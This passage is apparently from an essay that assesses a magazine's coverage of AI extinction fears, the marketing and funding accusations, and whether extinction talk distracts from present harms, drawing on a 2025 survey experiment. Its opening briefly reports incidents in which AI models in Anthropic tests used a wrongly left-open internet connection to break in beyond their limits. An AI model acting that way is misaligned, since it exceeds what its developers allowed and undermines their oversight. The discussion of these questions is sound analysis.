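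Stronger models and reported incidents therefore explain the timing better than hype does, but they probably don't explain it fully. Garfinkle also mentions anxiety about jobs and about data centres' heavy energy use, neither of which makes extinction more likely. Heaven made a fair point in 2023 that a fear can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth.

Unlike hype, the incidents are also evidence about the danger, though people disagree about how much. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) quotes Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents as generally "security incidents" and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start. Anthropic at first similarly blamed its own operations, because staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. After finding a fourth case, it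 put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be right, since leaving the tests connected and the models' use of that connection are separate faults. The break-ins show that developers cannot yet rely on their systems to stay within limits, but not that a stronger system would try to kill anyone.

### Was it marketing?

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the share sale. Coxon had expected the accusation of marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that executives tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. Nobody outside the companies can check what executives say in private. Coxon's finances are easier to check. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports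 that he left before his shares vested, so he would not profit from a higher valuation.

Other events also fit the marketing theory poorly. Garfinkle reports that Altman announced OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. He may have had other reasons, but a company that frightens people to raise its share price would normally then sell shares. Burrell suspected that the warnings were meant to keep regulators busy with something harmless. If so, they failed badly, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders defended it by pointing to what company leaders themselves admitted.

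Sceptics have an answer that does not depend on anyone lying. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe it. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news media decide who counts as an expert. Her complaint is fair up to a point, because training a model does not qualify anyone to predict the fate of humanity. But a company's head of alignment science should know whether the company knows how to control its future systems. And once sceptics accept that the builders sincerely believe in the danger, they have to show that the belief is mistaken. Ball does not show this, writing instead that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities.

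Other critics reverse Heaven's causal order and argue that talk of doom produces hype. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames doomers for persuading officials in Washington that language models would change the world, and so making the US government more aggressive in demanding them for military use. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contends that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, citing Heaven's interview with Hinton in a note. The interview shows that Hinton was frightened, but not that his fear sped anything up. Still, Marcus's mechanism is plausible, because a government that is told a technology could overpower humanity also has a reason to want it.

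Heaven left out funding altogether. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* credits three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. Their money helps to explain why there were campaigners ready with a statement in 2023, but it does little to explain why people signed it. A sentence on who paid for CAIS would have served Heaven's readers better than the word "agenda-pushing".

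### What the magazine told its readers in 2026

A week after Coxon's resignation, the magazine held a half-hour online event for subscribers on whether AI would kill everyone. There wasn't time for all their questions, so Heaven and the AI reporter Grace Huckins answered more of them in *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered*, published on 18 September.

The first question was "Am I going to die?" Huckins replied that everyone does eventually, and that AI might well be the cause, since AI-equipped drones already kill people in Ukraine and AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals would soon claim victims. Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, but considered the doomers eccentric and undeniably knowledgeable. They had been uncomfortably accurate about what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to align. Huckins wrote that this was reason enough to take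 them seriously, though it did not mean that their gravest predictions would come true.

Heaven flatly rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone, which he considered apocalyptic science fiction. He granted that AI might kill some people, perhaps through a swarm of agents attacking vital infrastructure, and said such scenarios seemed less far-fetched than they once had. He thought a pathogen designed with AI, or an economic collapse that led to war and famine, was possible but unlikely.

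Someone can consistently believe that AI could kill many people but not everyone, because killing everyone is far harder. But "no" is a stronger claim than "unlikely", and resemblance to science fiction is poor support for it. A few years earlier, hundreds of software agents conspiring to break into a company would also have sounded like science fiction.

Huckins had the better argument because it was based on what the doomers had predicted, not on their possible motives. But people remember successful forecasts more readily than failed ones, and most of Lovely's interviewees had recently moved their dates for dangerous AI slightly later. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and a good record of predicting what models can do is only indirect evidence about it.

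## Did the magazine think extinction talk distracts from present harms, and does it?

In 2023 the magazine's writers leaned toward the view that extinction talk distracts from present harms, but they mostly let their sources make the argument. Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance and fraud. Later experiments suggest that extinction warnings don't make the public less worried about these harms. It is less clear whether the warnings drew lawmakers' and donors' attention away from them, though the signs from 2023 mostly suggest they didn't.

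The claim that talk of extinction draws attention and political effort away from present harms was common in the summer of 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature*, quotes the journal's editors urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

### What the newsletters reported

Ten days after the CAIS statement, Tate Ryan-Mosley (2023) took up the subject in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, written for The Technocrat, a separate newsletter from The Algorithm. She had watched a digital rights conference in Costa Rica online that week and was surprised by how little the speakers' worries resembled the warnings from Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and others that she had been reading in the news.

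She herself listed misinformation, bias and the loss of privacy. Her examples included discriminatory algorithms that score people's risk of welfare fraud, and face recognition that is less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. Her sources added chatbots used for therapy, the environmental impact of computing, and low-paid ChatGPT moderators who developed post-traumatic stress.

The distraction claim came from one of those sources, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called extinction talk "a diversion tactic" by "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Ryan-Mosley did not point out that this doesn't fit Yoshua Bengio, whom she had just named as one of the people worried about extinction. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made a different objection, asking "Whose extinction?" when AI was already harming marginalised people. Her objection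 is about whose suffering counts, and it would hold even if extinction talk didn't distract from present harms.

Ryan-Mosley herself did not write that one concern displaces the other. But her headline called present harms "the real AI risks", which implies that extinction isn't a real risk, and she gave no argument for that.

Ten days later Heikkilä devoted most of The Algorithm to Meta. According to OODA Loop, the online version was titled "Meta's AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk are 'ridiculous'". The title attributes that opinion to Meta's leaders, and the text attributes the distraction claim to Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta. She told Heikkilä that a rational discussion requires multiplying the probability of an outcome by its cost. The people worried about extinction had put "an infinite cost on that outcome", she said, and this "takes the oxygen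 out of the room" for everything else.

Pineau is right that treating extinction as infinitely bad would make it outweigh every other concern, and some philosophers come close to such reasoning when they count everyone who might live in the future. But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on infinite harm. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, which can be compared with the toll of other problems. The doubtful number is the 1 percent, which Pineau doesn't address in her objection.

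### What Meta stood to gain

Yann LeCun and Pineau told Heikkilä that the doomers' ulterior motive was to influence the law. LeCun said that because OpenAI was ahead, the right thing for it to do was "to slam the door behind you". Meta had an equally clear interest in the law. It was giving models away, and Pineau explained that sharing technology lets a company steer how others develop it. Rules meant to prevent extinction would probably restrict such releases, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

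Heikkilä did not make this connection, and she was not the only reporter to hear Meta's message. Kahn (2023) covered a Meta event in Paris that same week for *Fortune*, in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*.

Meta's leaders repeated the argument in the autumn. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", and said hypothetical dangers were diverting attention from real ones such as the exploitation of workers. A day later, Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had called the fears a "moral panic" like earlier ones about video games and the bicycle. He also warned against premature calls for regulation.

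It is odd to complain that present harms get too little attention while arguing, in the same season, against rushing to regulate AI. Some of those harms were happening on Meta's own platforms. Ryan-Mosley's list began with recommendation algorithms that favour extreme content on sites such as Instagram, and the same issue of her newsletter mentioned an investigation that found large networks of Instagram accounts posting child sexual abuse material.

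None of this makes LeCun insincere. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes him attacking AI's "safety priesthood" after he left Meta and no longer had its business to defend. But his new company, AMI Labs, has its own stake, since it is betting that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

### Buolamwini and the price of speaking up

Heikkilä's reporting in October dealt much more directly with present harms. MIT Technology Review's *Joy Buolamwini* (2023) introduces a researcher who had shown, with Gebru, that commercial face recognition often failed to recognise Black people, especially Black women. In response, Google, IBM and Microsoft improved their software and backed away from selling it to the police. Buolamwini was now criticising the large models behind chatbots and image generators, which companies build from personal information and copyrighted work scraped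 from the internet. She told the magazine that this was "data colonialism", and that letting companies write their own rules would repeat an old mistake.

In that interview, she described enthusiasm as the distraction, saying people were "applauding the innovation while turning our head". Someone who fears extinction could agree with that. She argued that extinction talk itself distracts from present harms in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her book that the magazine published the same month. It said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This version of the claim is more useful than Gebru's because it concerns money and laws, which leave records, and doesn't require anyone to guess at motives.

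Heikkilä gave her own opinion in the headline of her 30 October issue, *People shouldn't pay such a high price for calling out AI harms* (2023). Gebru is an obvious example of such a person, since she says Google fired her for raising concerns about large language models. But sympathizing with people who expose harms is different from claiming that extinction talk distracts from those harms, because a company can punish an employee for reporting bias whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

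### Does the claim hold for the public?

The distraction claim starts from the fact that attention is limited, but that alone doesn't show that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Someone who begins to worry about extinction might spend less time thinking about biased algorithms, or less time on something unrelated to AI. They might also become more suspicious of AI in general and worry about both extinction and biased algorithms.

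*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with three online survey experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

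Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

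| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would their impact be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
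| How large would their impact be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven numbers are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction talk crowded out present harms. The exception is the drop in May, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in June with a larger American sample. Most of the other changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Based on a rough calculation from the June figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely on any of the three questions, so a large distraction effect of this kind seems implausible.

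One weakness of the ratings, though, is that participants can give every danger a high score, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose among them. The first experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the article's results cover only the ratings. Participants also judged that existential risks, if they happened, would have about as much impact as present harms. Few people who had thought about it would rate the impact of human extinction the same as that of biased software, so the scale may not measure quite what its wording suggests.

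Seeing five headlines once is also little exposure compared with months of news. The control group saw nothing, so the experiments don't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests.

Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, citing the experiments and declaring that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is fair if the claim is about ordinary people's worries, but many critics were talking about lawmakers. An essay in Scientific American, for instance, accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

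### Lawmakers, donors and newsrooms

No experiment has tested that version of the claim, and the record of 2023 is only suggestive. Two weeks after the CAIS statement, the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act. The draft, which Heikkilä's June newsletter summarised, included a total ban on predictive policing and on real-time biometric surveillance in public places. Present harms plainly stayed on the agenda despite the warnings, but work on the act had begun years earlier, so the vote can't show that the warnings had no effect.

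President Biden's executive order of 30 October is better evidence, because his officials wrote it after the warnings. It covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant.

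The British summit in November fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four sessions on risks were about extreme dangers. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Anyone who claims that the extinction warnings took laws or money away from present harms should be able to give examples, and the magazine's sources gave none. The executive order might have gone further on bias without the warnings, but nobody can test that. The magazine's own newsletters even suggest the opposite effect. Ryan-Mosley introduced her list of harms with the warnings from Altman and Hinton, which gave her an occasion to write about welfare algorithms.

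### Two complaints about the press

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, thinks reporters were too easy on the people giving the warnings. In Freethink, she asks journalists to find out who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. She wants them to name two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around online forums and tries to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Her example of missing context is that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

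Her charge that the press repeated the warnings uncritically hardly applies to this magazine, which gave doubters most of the space. The charge about funding applies to Heikkilä as it did to Heaven, since she did not explain in her June issue who paid for the campaigns Meta was criticising. Ryan-Mosley also did not mention who funded the critics she quoted.

Arguments based on funding can also go too far. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction, which is not what one would expect if campaigns about extinction risk had created the distrust.

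Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects to a documentary that puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Credentials are reasonable to ask about, but they favour her side less than that pairing implies, because Hinton and Bengio have them too.

Nicholas Carlini has nearly the opposite complaint, about the debate as a whole. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, written in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, places present harms and extinction on one spectrum. Machine-learning systems already influence parole decisions and screen tenants. Somewhat better ones could run phishing scams and surveillance at a scale no human staff could manage, and better ones still could put millions out of work. Extinction is at the far end, and Carlini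 thinks it is less likely than the other harms and would come later. When the debate is only about whether AI will kill everyone, he argues, people who worry about bias answer no alongside people who see no problem at all, and only the doomers are left telling the public to be afraid. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had also argued that people could discuss both kinds of danger.

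Carlini would start with the nearer harms, because people find them believable and rules made for them could later be extended to the worst ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give him some support, having tested messages on the public and concluded that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. Carlini admits that his plan fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within weeks, since there would be no time to learn from smaller disasters.

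The measures that would reduce present harms only partly overlap with those that would reduce the risk of extinction. Independent audits and legal liability would help with both biased software and dangerous models. Paying moderators properly would not make extinction less likely, and a pause in training larger models would not fix a face-recognition system that the police already use. The two aims can conflict over open release, which lets outsiders find faults in a model but also makes the model impossible to recall.

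Carlini's criticism therefore applies more to Ryan-Mosley's headline than to her reporting. She herself wrote that companies were releasing large language models without risk assessments and with little apparent thought for misuse, a claim people in either camp could have agreed with. Heikkilä's June issue makes the two camps look more opposed, because it has Meta's executives make the case for present harms and quotes nobody who worried about both.

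The same dispute returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 14 September, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively, in an article titled *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The same day, Lennard (2026) wrote in *The Intercept* that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, in an article titled *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But that opposition had grown during the three years after the CAIS statement, when talk of existential risk was supposedly distracting people from present harms.
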